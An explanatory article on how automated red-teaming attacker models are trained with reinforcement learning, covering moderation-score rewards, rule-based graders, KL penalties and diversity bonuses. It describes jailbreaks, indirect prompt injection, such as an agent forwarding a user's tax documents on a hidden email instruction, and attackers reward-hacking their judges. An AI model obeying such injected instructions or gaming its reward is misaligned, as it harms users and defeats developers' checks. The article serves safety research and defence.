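# Rewarding automated red-teaming models with moderation scores, rule checks and diversity bonuses

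## How an attacker model is trained, and what its reward has to measure

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses and fix them before other people exploit them. An attack on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, is usually a piece of text, and it succeeds when the model does something its developer has tried to prevent. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes the aim as finding as many different ways to break a system as possible. Teams of people have typically done this work, but their exercises take a long time to design and run. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces an automated red teamer of that name, says that people alone cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model.

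Developers train one language model to attack another. The attacker writes the attacks, the target receives them, and an automatic judge decides whether each attack worked. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a higher number, called the reward. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way in 2022, using a classifier's score as the reward. By 2024 OpenAI was using a reward that combined moderation models, checks for a specific goal and a bonus for variety (*Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, 2024). Its attacker GPT-Red followed in 2026, trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

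### One training round

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), from Microsoft, gives a small, fully specified example in which a 14-billion-parameter attacker is trained against a smaller target. Each round begins with an instruction that names one harmful behaviour from a public benchmark and leaves the choice of tactic to the attacker. The attacker writes 16 attacks meant to elicit that behaviour, which differ because it samples its words at random from its own probabilities. The target answers each attack, and a purpose-built classifier scores each answer 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The set has 96 behaviours, so one batch contains 1,536 scored attacks.

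The training algorithm then compares each attack's reward with the rewards of the other attacks on the same behaviour (the group-relative advantage). It adjusts the attacker's weights to make the words of above-average attacks more probable in that context and those of below-average attacks less probable. The updated attacker writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats. In this study, a full round consists of two such batches, 3,072 attacks in total, and ends with an update of the target. In Tava's three runs, the median share of successful training attacks rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three, even though the target was also training to resist.

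The algorithm needs only a score from the target. It does not need a gradient showing how a small change in the attack's wording would change the target's answer, and no such gradient exists because text is made of discrete words. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in which the program that updates the attacker never contacts the target or the judge. This separation makes it easy to swap one judge for another, but it also means that any mistake in the score passes straight into the attacker's training.

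*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker try drafts on the target and revise them before it submits a final attack. Only the final attack is scored, and it earns a reward of 0 if it breaks the rules of the scenario, however the target responds.

Training has to start from a model that will write attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI study behind the company's combined reward, started from a model that follows instructions but has no safety training, because a model with safety training may refuse the task.

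### The objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective as follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big], \qquad z\sim\mathcal{D},\;\; x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z),\;\; y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)$$

Reading from the right, in the order in which things happen:

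- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of instructions for the attacker, and $z$ is one instruction drawn from it.
- $\pi$ is the attacker, treated as a set of probabilities over every text it might write in response to $z$, and $x$ is the attack it writes.
- $p$ is the target, and $y$ is its answer to $x$.
- $R(y)$ is the reward, a number that is higher the worse the answer is from the developer's point of view.
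- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the attacker as it was before training.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these random draws, and $\max_{\pi}$ means that training looks for the attacker that makes the average as large as possible.

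The KL penalty is easier to grasp from its own formula, which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give in a general form for language models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)}\right]$$

The penalty depends on how much more probable the attacker's outputs have become than they were under the reference model. For each attack the trained attacker writes, its current probability is divided by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of that ratio is averaged over many attacks and multiplied by $\beta$. If training has changed nothing, the result is zero. If it has made a typical attack ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is about 0.05, on a scale where a successful attack earns 1. Because logarithms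 grow slowly, even a hundred-million-fold increase would bring a penalty of only about 0.37, so a small $\beta$ still lets the attacker move far from the reference model.

Researchers usually add the penalty to keep attacks close to natural language. An attacker rewarded only for success might drift into gibberish that happens to work on the target, and the penalty discourages this because gibberish is very improbable under the reference model. Shah and colleagues say the penalty also helps prevent the attacker from over-optimising an imperfect reward and forgetting earlier skills. But a heavy penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting model, which Hong and colleagues found makes it much less effective when that model is a poor red teamer.

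There are far too many possible texts to compute the divergence exactly, so algorithms estimate it from the attacks they have sampled. Older methods subtract the estimate from the reward. Tava instead adds it, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, with a weight of 0.005, and Liu and colleagues do the same with a weight of 0.02. Shah and colleagues show that this popular version does not follow the true slope of the objective above, though it stayed stable in their experiments, which trained models on mathematics rather than red teaming. Two attackers with the same stated $\beta$ may therefore face rather different constraints.

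The reward $R(y)$ depends only on the target's answer. An attack that a real person might write and one that nobody would ever write get the same reward if they produce the same answer, and the thousandth copy of an attack gets as much reward as the first.

### Two tasks, and why only one has a general judge

Research on combined rewards mostly concerns two tasks. The first is eliciting unsafe content, which researchers often call jailbreaking. The attacker plays a user who wants the target to produce something its developer forbids, such as advice on committing a crime. The second is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example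 in which a user asks an agent to summarise unread mail, and the agent obeys an instruction in one of the messages to forward tax documents to a stranger.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the user makes a harmful request, which the target can simply refuse. In an injection, the user's request is innocent, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the target has to read to do its job, such as one email among several. Refusing everything would block the attack but fail the user, so the target should ignore the hidden instruction and complete the user's request.

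The same difference determines what kind of judge is possible. For unsafe content, a developer can use a moderation classifier, a model that estimates whether a text breaks a general content policy. Beutel and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, took its highest score across all categories of harm, and counted an attack as successful when that score passed 0.5. The classifier does not need information about the attacker's goal, because detailed encouragement of violence, for example, breaks the policy whichever attack produced it.

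Injection has no such classifier. Beutel and colleagues set goals for this task such as getting the target to add a link, insert an image, use a certain phrase or answer in a certain style, none of which is wrong in itself. A reply with a link to a shoe shop is good if the user asked where to buy shoes, but it is evidence of a hijacking if the user asked for a news summary and the link came from an instruction buried in a web page. A judge given only the general policy cannot tell these cases apart, so each goal needs its own check. Earlier methods all require a single reward that works for every example, so Beutel and colleagues could not compare their method with them on injection.

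For agents that take actions, the check can be more mechanical. If the goal is to make the agent send a file or change a price, a program can check the record of the agent's actions, though somebody still has to specify the goal first.

### What developers want from the attacks

Most studies report the attack success rate, which in its simplest form is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Wallace and colleagues instead define it as the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% by the simple definition, but about 65% if the attacker gets ten independent tries at each goal and any success counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons mix rates that measure different things. They also stress that the judge is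 only a stand-in, often a poor one, for the developer's own definition of success.

Even a sound success rate leaves out much of what makes a set of attacks useful. He and colleagues compared two existing attackers on the same small target. During training, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of cases and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The researchers then trained the target to resist each attacker's successful attacks and tested it against three attack methods it had not seen before. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the version trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the version trained on RL-Hammer's, so the attacker with twice the success rate produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition, because training on thousands of rewordings of one idea may fix only one vulnerability. The two attackers also differ in other ways, so the result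 doesn't show that repetition was the cause, but it casts doubt on the assumption that more successes make better training material.

The extreme form of repetition is mode collapse, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines as a model settling on a few dominant outputs although many alternatives would earn a comparable reward. For example, an attacker with twenty workable tactics could happen to succeed first by presenting its request as dialogue for a play. Training would make plays more probable, so the next batch would contain more of them, and more would succeed. After some hundreds of updates, the attacker would write almost nothing else, and the developer would not know that the other nineteen tactics also work.

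To reward variety, or even to notice its absence, a developer needs a number for how alike two texts are. The common method starts with an embedding: a separate model converts each text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. That model has learned to give texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then measures the angle between two arrows $u$ and $v$:

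$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. Identical directions give 1, a right angle gives 0, and opposite directions give −1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the cosine distance. Tava averages this distance over all pairs of attacks on the same behaviour and divides by the figure for the untrained attacker, so a result of 0.75 means a quarter of the original spread has been lost. This measure doesn't show how two attacks differ, because a change of subject and a change of tactic can both change a vector's direction.

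Developers also want attacks that a real adversary could carry out. Beutel and colleagues exclude methods that add strings of odd characters to a request, arguing that no user would write them, and prefer short, simple attacks because real people are more likely to stumble on those. For GPT-Red, realism depends mostly on what an outsider could control. An outsider might control some text on a web page but not the search tool that fetches the page, so Wallace and colleagues use ordinary programs and language models to reject attacks that alter anything the outsider couldn't. In the jailbreaking task, they also reject attacks that contain the forbidden material and ask for it back in another form, such as a translation, because the target then gives the user nothing new.

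Finally, the target's failures have to be real. An attacker can also earn reward through reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as intended. Suppose a judge gives a high score to any text with enough violent words in it. An attacker could exploit this weakness in the judge and collect full reward by asking the target to summarise a famous battle, even though the target would have done nothing wrong by answering.

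Liu and colleagues found less contrived cases at the bank. In one of their tasks, the attacker must write a text that contains a given piece of personal information without a detector finding it. If the attacker leaves the information out, the detector finds nothing, which would count as a success without a further check. Their reward is therefore zero unless the information is present. They also found that their judge, a strong general-purpose model, credited some attacks with making the target break the intended policy when it had not. They note that a judge's error does not by itself show that the attacker has learned to exploit it. Further training can still reinforce attacks that were rewarded in error.

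No single score covers all of this. A moderation classifier can recognise a harmful answer, but it gives the same score however many times the attacker has already drawn out that answer. A check for one stated goal can tell a hijacked reply from a helpful one, but it also gives full reward for repeats. A bonus for dissimilar attacks encourages variety, but on its own it would reward attacks that never work. Researchers therefore add or multiply several signals together, which gives the attacker several things to exploit instead of one.

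## Moderation classifier scores as a reward

Companies built moderation models to screen user inputs and their products' outputs, and researchers later used them as judges for red teaming. Many of these models return a separate score for each category of forbidden content.

### What the models learn and return

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation system. OpenAI began with a written policy on sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and graded some of these by severity. Under hate, for example, a call for violence against a group is rated more severe than a derogatory stereotype, and quoting a hateful remark to comment on it is not a violation. Annotators labelled texts by this policy, and a model learned to predict their labels. It returned eight scores, one for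 each of the five broad categories and one each for the most severe sexual, hateful and violent content.

Violations were hard to find because only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The team therefore used an earlier version of the model to score a large random sample of user traffic. Annotators then labelled some texts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test of this method, about 40% of the chosen texts contained a violation, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen purely at random. The team also added public datasets and texts written by GPT-3. The model still learned accidental patterns, such as giving high hate scores to texts containing a "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

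The current version of OpenAI's moderation model is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. It returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, and its categories now include advice on committing illicit acts. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that its accuracy varies considerably between categories. Accuracy is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged texts that break the policy with the share of violations that the model catches, across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier gets 1. The model gets 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the gap may come from how rare each category is in the test set, since rarity lowers this measure.

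Developers can instead download Meta's Llama Guard 4 and run it on a single graphics processor. Its model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, lists 14 categories, including privacy, defamation and the abuse of tools that run code. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for the categories violated. To get a score, a developer can take the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token, a method that Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes for the previous generation. This gives one overall score instead of one per category. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones.

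### From category scores to a reward

The highest category score, which Beutel and colleagues used, can be written as:

$$R(y)=\max_{k}\, s_k(y)$$

Here $s_k(y)$ is the score of the target's answer $y$ in category $k$. Suppose an answer scores 0.10 for harassment, 0.62 for violence and 0.05 for self-harm. The maximum is 0.62, so the attack counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5. The developer can reward the attacker with either the raw score, 0.62, or the yes/no result, 1.

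The choice between a yes/no reward and the raw score matters most early in training, when nearly every attack fails, because raw scores let the attacker improve in small steps. For example, suppose four attacks on the same behaviour get answers that score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. With a yes/no reward, all four earn 0, so none is better than average and the attacker learns nothing from them. With the raw score, the average is 0.15 and the fourth attack has a group-relative advantage of about 1.6, so training makes attacks like it more probable, although it has not succeeded yet.

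The drawback is that the score doesn't measure severity. OpenAI's developer guide defines each score as the model's confidence that the text contains content in a given category. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 may mean that the answer has become more harmful, or only that it looks more like texts that annotators labelled as violations. The raw score also keeps increasing the attacker's reward above the threshold, so an answer at 0.95 gets a higher reward than one at 0.62, even if a person would find them equally bad.

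Raw scores are therefore only as good as the classifier's calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the texts it scores at 0.8, about 80% really are violations. Accurate classifiers can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several open moderation models and finds that two of the most accurate, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, rank worse on measures that penalise confident mistakes. When the raw score is the reward, a harmless answer wrongly scored at 0.99 gets almost twice the reward of one wrongly scored at 0.51, whereas a yes/no reward would treat them the same. OpenAI says it calibrates its scores, but also warns in its guide that policies built on them may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model. An attacker trained before an upgrade may therefore have had a different reward from one trained after it.

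### The first attackers trained on a classifier's score

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker started as a copy of the same model. They found that ready-made classifiers were inaccurate when they scored a reply without the conversation before it, so they trained their own, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. This classifier agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time.

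The attacker's training had three stages. First, the researchers asked Gopher for half a million questions to put to someone, with no mention of causing offence. The chatbot gave an offensive reply to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 questions. Second, they trained the attacker to imitate the successful questions. Third, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=-\log(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. An attack without a question mark earned −3. The logarithm stretches the top of the scale: raising $r$ from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.90. The reward therefore favours replies that the classifier is almost certain about.

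The researchers ran the third stage with three strengths of KL penalty. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares each question's wording with that of many others from the same source. A higher value means the questions are more alike.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, before training | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| After imitating successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
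| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 |

With the strongest penalty, the attacker roughly matched people on both measures. Weakening the penalty tripled the attacker's success but made its questions much more alike. At a penalty weight of 0.30, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply.

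The same classifier supplied the reward and counted the successes, so the 42.3% includes any replies that it wrongly labelled offensive. It did make such errors on the attacker's questions. When Perez and colleagues used it to rate them, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as chatbot replies. The hostile person always spoke first in its training conversations, so it had learned to associate opening lines with offence. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, so that the question no longer opened the conversation, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

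### Building the classifier as part of the red teaming

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, object to starting from a ready-made classifier. They argue that if a classifier can already recognise the failures, the developer could use it to filter the target's training data or answers, and red teaming would add little. They propose building the classifier during the exercise instead. The red team samples a wide range of the target's ordinary outputs, people label them, and the team trains a classifier on the labelled outputs and then an attacker against that classifier.

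In their main experiment, they looked for false statements by a version of GPT-3. People labelled 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team added the third label after reading the outputs, many of which were opinions or too vague to judge. Five classifiers, trained on these labels, together provided the reward. They classified 30% of the model's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of the statements it made in response to the trained attacker.

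For comparison, the researchers trained another attacker against classifiers built from an existing dataset of true and false claims. It scored even better, with those classifiers rating 95% of the resulting statements false, up from 61%. But the statements were not particularly likely to be untrue. Many were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, which the classifiers still had to label true or false because those were their only two labels. Using labels from ChatGPT instead of people led to a similar failure.

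This is good evidence that a high score can be meaningless. It is weaker evidence that the custom classifier worked, because the classifiers that supplied the reward also produced the 74% figure, and in validation they had recognised only 44% of the false statements. Many of the printed examples are garbled sentences about American politics. A second experiment, on toxic text from the smaller GPT-2, had a better check because the researchers counted successes with a separate toxicity classifier, which had also provided the training labels in place of human labellers. The toxic share of outputs rose from under 1% to 31%.

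Both attackers also received a bonus for variety. Without it, the GPT-3 attacker wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples, and the GPT-2 attacker settled on a repetitive pattern that never produced toxic text.

There is at least a partial answer to the argument about filtering. A filter blocks a bad reply but leaves its cause in place. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, traced an offensive joke that the chatbot kept telling back to Gopher's training data, which contained 546 copies that a developer could delete. A filter with the error rate that Meta reports for Llama Guard 4 would also block about one harmless reply in nine.

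### What a general score offers, and what it leaves out

A general moderation score is convenient because the same classifier can score every answer, so nobody has to list the attacker's goals or write a check for each one. It is also cheap, which matters when each batch contains more than a thousand attacks, and OpenAI's moderation model is free. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems and found that the best specialised moderation models detected 93–96% of harmful content, as much as the best general-purpose language models. Specialised models also typically ran about five times faster. However, the test texts were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and an attacker's borderline results are harder to judge.

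The first drawback of this generality is that the score does not depend on the attacker's goal. If an attacker is told to get advice on laundering money but instead provokes insults, it still earns full reward because the insults break the policy. Beutel and colleagues gave an attacker a specific goal for each attack but rewarded it using only the moderation score and a length penalty. The attacker learned to ignore its goals. Nearly all of its attacks succeeded according to the Moderation API, but its success rate was 0% on a check for the assigned goals.

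An attacker that can choose which harm to elicit will tend to choose an easy one, and taking the maximum score over categories strengthens this tendency. In the earlier example, where violence scored 0.62, the attacker could raise the self-harm score from 0.05 to 0.60 without increasing its reward, whereas any increase in the violence score would raise the reward immediately. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that an attacker trained on a typical content-safety model may elicit only profanity, even if that safety model can detect much else, though they did not measure this.

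A category may also be easy for the attacker because the classifier detects it well, rather than because the target is weak there. OpenAI's figures show that its moderation model is much less accurate on illicit advice than on sexual content. If part of that gap comes from missed violations, an attacker that elicits illicit advice will often receive a low reward, and training will push it towards sexual content even when the target produces illicit advice more readily.

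A moderation policy can also cover content that is not a failure. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury, and the guide's example, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8. According to the guide, a refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. A developer who uses these scores as a reward may therefore reward some answers in which the target behaved well.

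Other failures fall outside the policy, and Perez and colleagues needed separate checks to find them even in a simple chatbot. They searched replies for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training data, and found 1,709 cases of leaked data. They also searched for contact details using patterns such as the format of a phone number. Some replies gave a real hospital's number as the chatbot's own, which harms the hospital but contains nothing offensive for a classifier to detect.

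The gap is wider for agents. Padmakumar and colleagues note that most content-safety datasets contain few or no examples of data theft, malware or exploits of known software flaws. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers data theft. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction to forward a user's tax documents, the record may show only an email address, an attachment and a polite confirmation. Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category for answers that contain sensitive personal information, but an agent that correctly summarises the same documents for their owner could trigger it as well.

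Newer classifiers make the policy easier to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight model that reasons from a policy the developer supplies, and recommends it for new harms and for cases with too few examples to train a classifier. A developer could write a policy against data theft and use the model immediately, but the model would still need the user's request to distinguish theft from a task the user asked for.

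## Rule-based rewards: checking whether a specific goal was reached

A rule-based reward scores whether one stated criterion was met, such as whether a reply contains a link to a certain website. A developer can write a different criterion for every attack, whereas a moderation classifier applies the same policy to every text. The check is usually a yes/no question to a language model, called the grader, and the reward is the probability the grader assigns to "yes".

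### From safe behaviour to successful attacks

Researchers first used such rules to make a model behave well. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow a list of plain-language rules, one of which forbids stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups. Human raters checked the chatbot's replies against one rule at a time, and their labels were used to train a second model to estimate whether the chatbot had broken a given rule. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that the raters labelled more than 14,000 conversations.

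The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to grade answers during GPT-4's training, instead of training a separate grader on human labels. The grader received an answer and a human-written rubric, such as a set of rules in multiple-choice form. The model in training received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

Mu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, noticed that language models classify more accurately when asked one narrow question than when rating an answer against a whole policy. They therefore split the policy into propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a brief apology or judgmental language. They estimated how likely each proposition was to be true from the grader's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

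Rules then rank the combinations. If a request calls for a refusal, an answer that apologises and declines without judging the user is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and an answer that complies is unacceptable. The researchers estimate how well an answer fits each class by multiplying the relevant probabilities. For example, an answer with a 0.9 chance of containing an apology, a 0.95 chance of declining and a 0.8 chance of not being judgmental scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68, for "ideal". They then rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 across the classes.

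The total reward adds these estimates to an ordinary score for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is the answer, each $\phi_i$ is one of the estimated probabilities, and $w_i$ is its weight. $N$ ranged from 18 to 23, depending on the kind of response the request called for. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality order for each request, then looked for weights that would put every better answer at least one point above every worse one.

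In a blind comparison by members of the team, the resulting model avoided disallowed content in 97% of its answers and complied with 97% of safe requests. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided disallowed content every time but complied with only 85% of safe requests. The rule-based version required only 518 human-labelled answers, which the team used to tune the wording of the questions.

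The method depends heavily on the grader. A grader comparable in size to GPT-4 judged about 93.6% of the propositions correctly, the next size down about 74.8%, and the smallest about 43.8%. These figures are probably too high, because the team measured them on the same 518 answers it had used for tuning. Models trained with smaller graders also refused more safe requests.

Red teaming reverses the reward used in safety training. When a grader answers "yes" to the question "Does this text explain how to embezzle money?", safety training lowers the reward of the model that wrote the text, while red teaming raises the reward of the attacker that elicited the text from the target model.

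The reversal also changes the effect of a grader's mistake. In safety training, a false "yes" to that question penalises a harmless answer and makes the model more cautious, whereas in red teaming it rewards the attacker for a failed attack. Mu and colleagues also combine about twenty estimates with a helpfulness score, so one error changes only part of the reward. When an attack is graded on a single question, one error can decide the whole reward.

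### Writing goals and questions automatically

Beutel and colleagues needed questions for thousands of training examples, too many to write by hand, so they had a language model write them. Each of the model's outputs pairs an instruction, which describes what the attacker should make the target do, with a criterion for judging the target's answer.

For prompt injection, the researchers generated pairs from a few examples. They showed the model one pair about telling the user that they have won a car and another about exercise, and asked for 200 more that were varied, fairly random and irrelevant. In the exercise pair, the instruction is to persuade the user to do daily exercise, and the criterion is "urges daily exercise". The instruction goes into the attacker's prompt, along with a plain sample attack that simply asks any AI reading it to give that advice. The criterion becomes the question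 "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and the reward is:

$$R(y)=P(\text{yes}\mid q,\,y)$$

where $q$ is the question and $y$ is the target's answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news page in which the attacker has hidden some text. If the summary ends by recommending a walk every day, the grader might give "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the attacker would earn 0.9. If the summary only mentions that a politician jogs, the attacker might earn 0.1. As with a raw moderation score, the number measures the grader's confidence, not how strongly the target urged exercise.

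The grader does not see the user's request, so the method is reliable only if the goal is unrelated to that request. For example, if the goal is to make the model recommend exercise, a user who asks how to sleep better might get that advice without any attack, and the grader would still count it as a success.

Beutel and colleagues used a more specific template for their other injection goals, such as links and set phrases, many of which are easy to judge. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* notes that rules suit tasks with clear requirements and are harder to apply to subjective tasks like writing a good essay. A grader can tell fairly reliably whether a reply contains a certain phrase, but it is much harder to judge whether the reply is persuasive.

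For unsafe content, the researchers started with an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. A language model, shown three worked examples, turned each request into a goal and a criterion. This gave 5,000 examples for training and 654 for testing. The original requests covered many different harms but would rarely work on the target unchanged, so the attacker had to find versions that did. The researchers averaged the answer to the question with the moderation score, and the attacker mostly optimized for the moderation score.

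Separate goals can widen the search for failures. A target that refuses to explain how to hijack a car may still explain how to launder money, and an attacker scored with a separate question for each goal has an incentive to try both. However, nobody can test thousands of generated questions as carefully as Mu and colleagues tested their short list of propositions.

### An attacker for goals it has not seen

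Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA asked whether an attacker trained on generated questions could also pursue new goals. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Garak includes detectors, many of which are programs that search an answer for fixed patterns. The researchers kept these detectors out of the main training runs to use them as a separate test.

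The 15 training goals were mostly kinds of offensive content, such as insults, threats and profanity. For each goal, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote five yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" means the target did what the attacker wanted. It also wrote specific versions of each goal and general ways to disguise a request. Combining these produced 36,220 prompts for the attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The team had first tested three models by having each write questions and use them to grade old answers. All three agreed with garak's detectors to a similar degree, so the team chose the one whose licence best suited commercial use.

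The attacker received −0.2 if its output was too badly formatted for a program to find an attack in it, 0 if the attack failed, and 1 if it succeeded. Because of the small penalty, the attacker can learn the correct format before any of its attacks succeed. If one of four outputs is malformed and the other three fail, the average reward is −0.05. The three well-formed attacks score above this average, so training makes their format more probable.

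In earlier trials on one goal at a time, the team also tried rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and found little difference. This is unsurprising, because a group with only two kinds of outcome gets the same group-relative advantages under both schemes. The schemes differ only for groups that contain all three outcomes (a malformed output, a failure and a success).

The researchers compared two judges during training, either Qwen3-8B in every run or whichever model was under attack. Using the target as its own judge generally worked better, which may be because of model size. The two options were the same when Qwen3-8B was the target, and the other two targets, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B, are both larger than Qwen3-8B.

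The team chose its best attacker by its success on a validation set of training goals, and compared it with the same model before training:

| Goals | How the researchers judged success | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals, with new prompts | Generated questions, answered by Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33.89% | 85% |
| Unseen goals | Garak's detectors | 20.87% | 29.35% |

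Training raised success by about 51 percentage points on familiar goals and about 8 on unseen ones, so much of the attacker's skill may be specific to the training goals. Success on some unseen goals also peaked after the first of three passes through the training data, which supports this. But the two rows differ in other ways. The unseen goals mostly concerned code, such as malware or programs that import nonexistent software packages, and the detectors measure success differently from the questions. The questions may also favour the trained attacker, since training rewarded it for getting a "yes" to them, although a larger model answered them in the test.

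Another attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, outperforming the attacker with the best validation score. Success on training goals therefore did not reliably predict which attacker would generalise best. Padmakumar and colleagues say they would have preferred human judges, but only specialists could tell whether some of the answers were harmful.

### Three kinds of check

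Developers use three kinds of check. They can ask a language model questions, run a program on the target's output or on the state of the system, or check whether the attack itself was allowed.

A language model is a suitable grader when the target could achieve the goal in many ways. No list of phrases would cover every way to urge exercise, but a language model can recognise most of them. It can also grade by degree. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues score how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer for the violation they are testing.

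The formula for a graded judgement needs care. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores the target's answer from 0 to 10 on three qualities: how well it fits the request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The reward depends on the product

$$a\,(c+d)$$

so an answer that ignores the request earns nothing, however harmful it is. Harm and detail are added, however, so one can stand in for the other. A perfectly relevant, fully detailed and completely harmless answer would get 10 × (0 + 10) = 100, half of the maximum of 200.

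A programmatic test suits goals that a developer can state exactly. Some of GPT-Red's training tasks give the target a rule from the developer, such as never to reveal a PIN, to make certain replacements in a text or to put its output in a fixed structure. A program then checks whether the target followed the rule. For agents, a program can inspect the system afterwards. If the attacker's goal was to have a directory deleted, for example, the program can check whether the directory still exists.

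Liu and colleagues use both kinds of check. A language model grades how far the target has broken a stated policy, but when the attacker's goal is to make the target refuse something it should accept, the system records whether the target refused. This second check needs no judge, so a judge's errors can't affect the reward. It does rely on the request being harmless, because refusing a harmful one would be correct.

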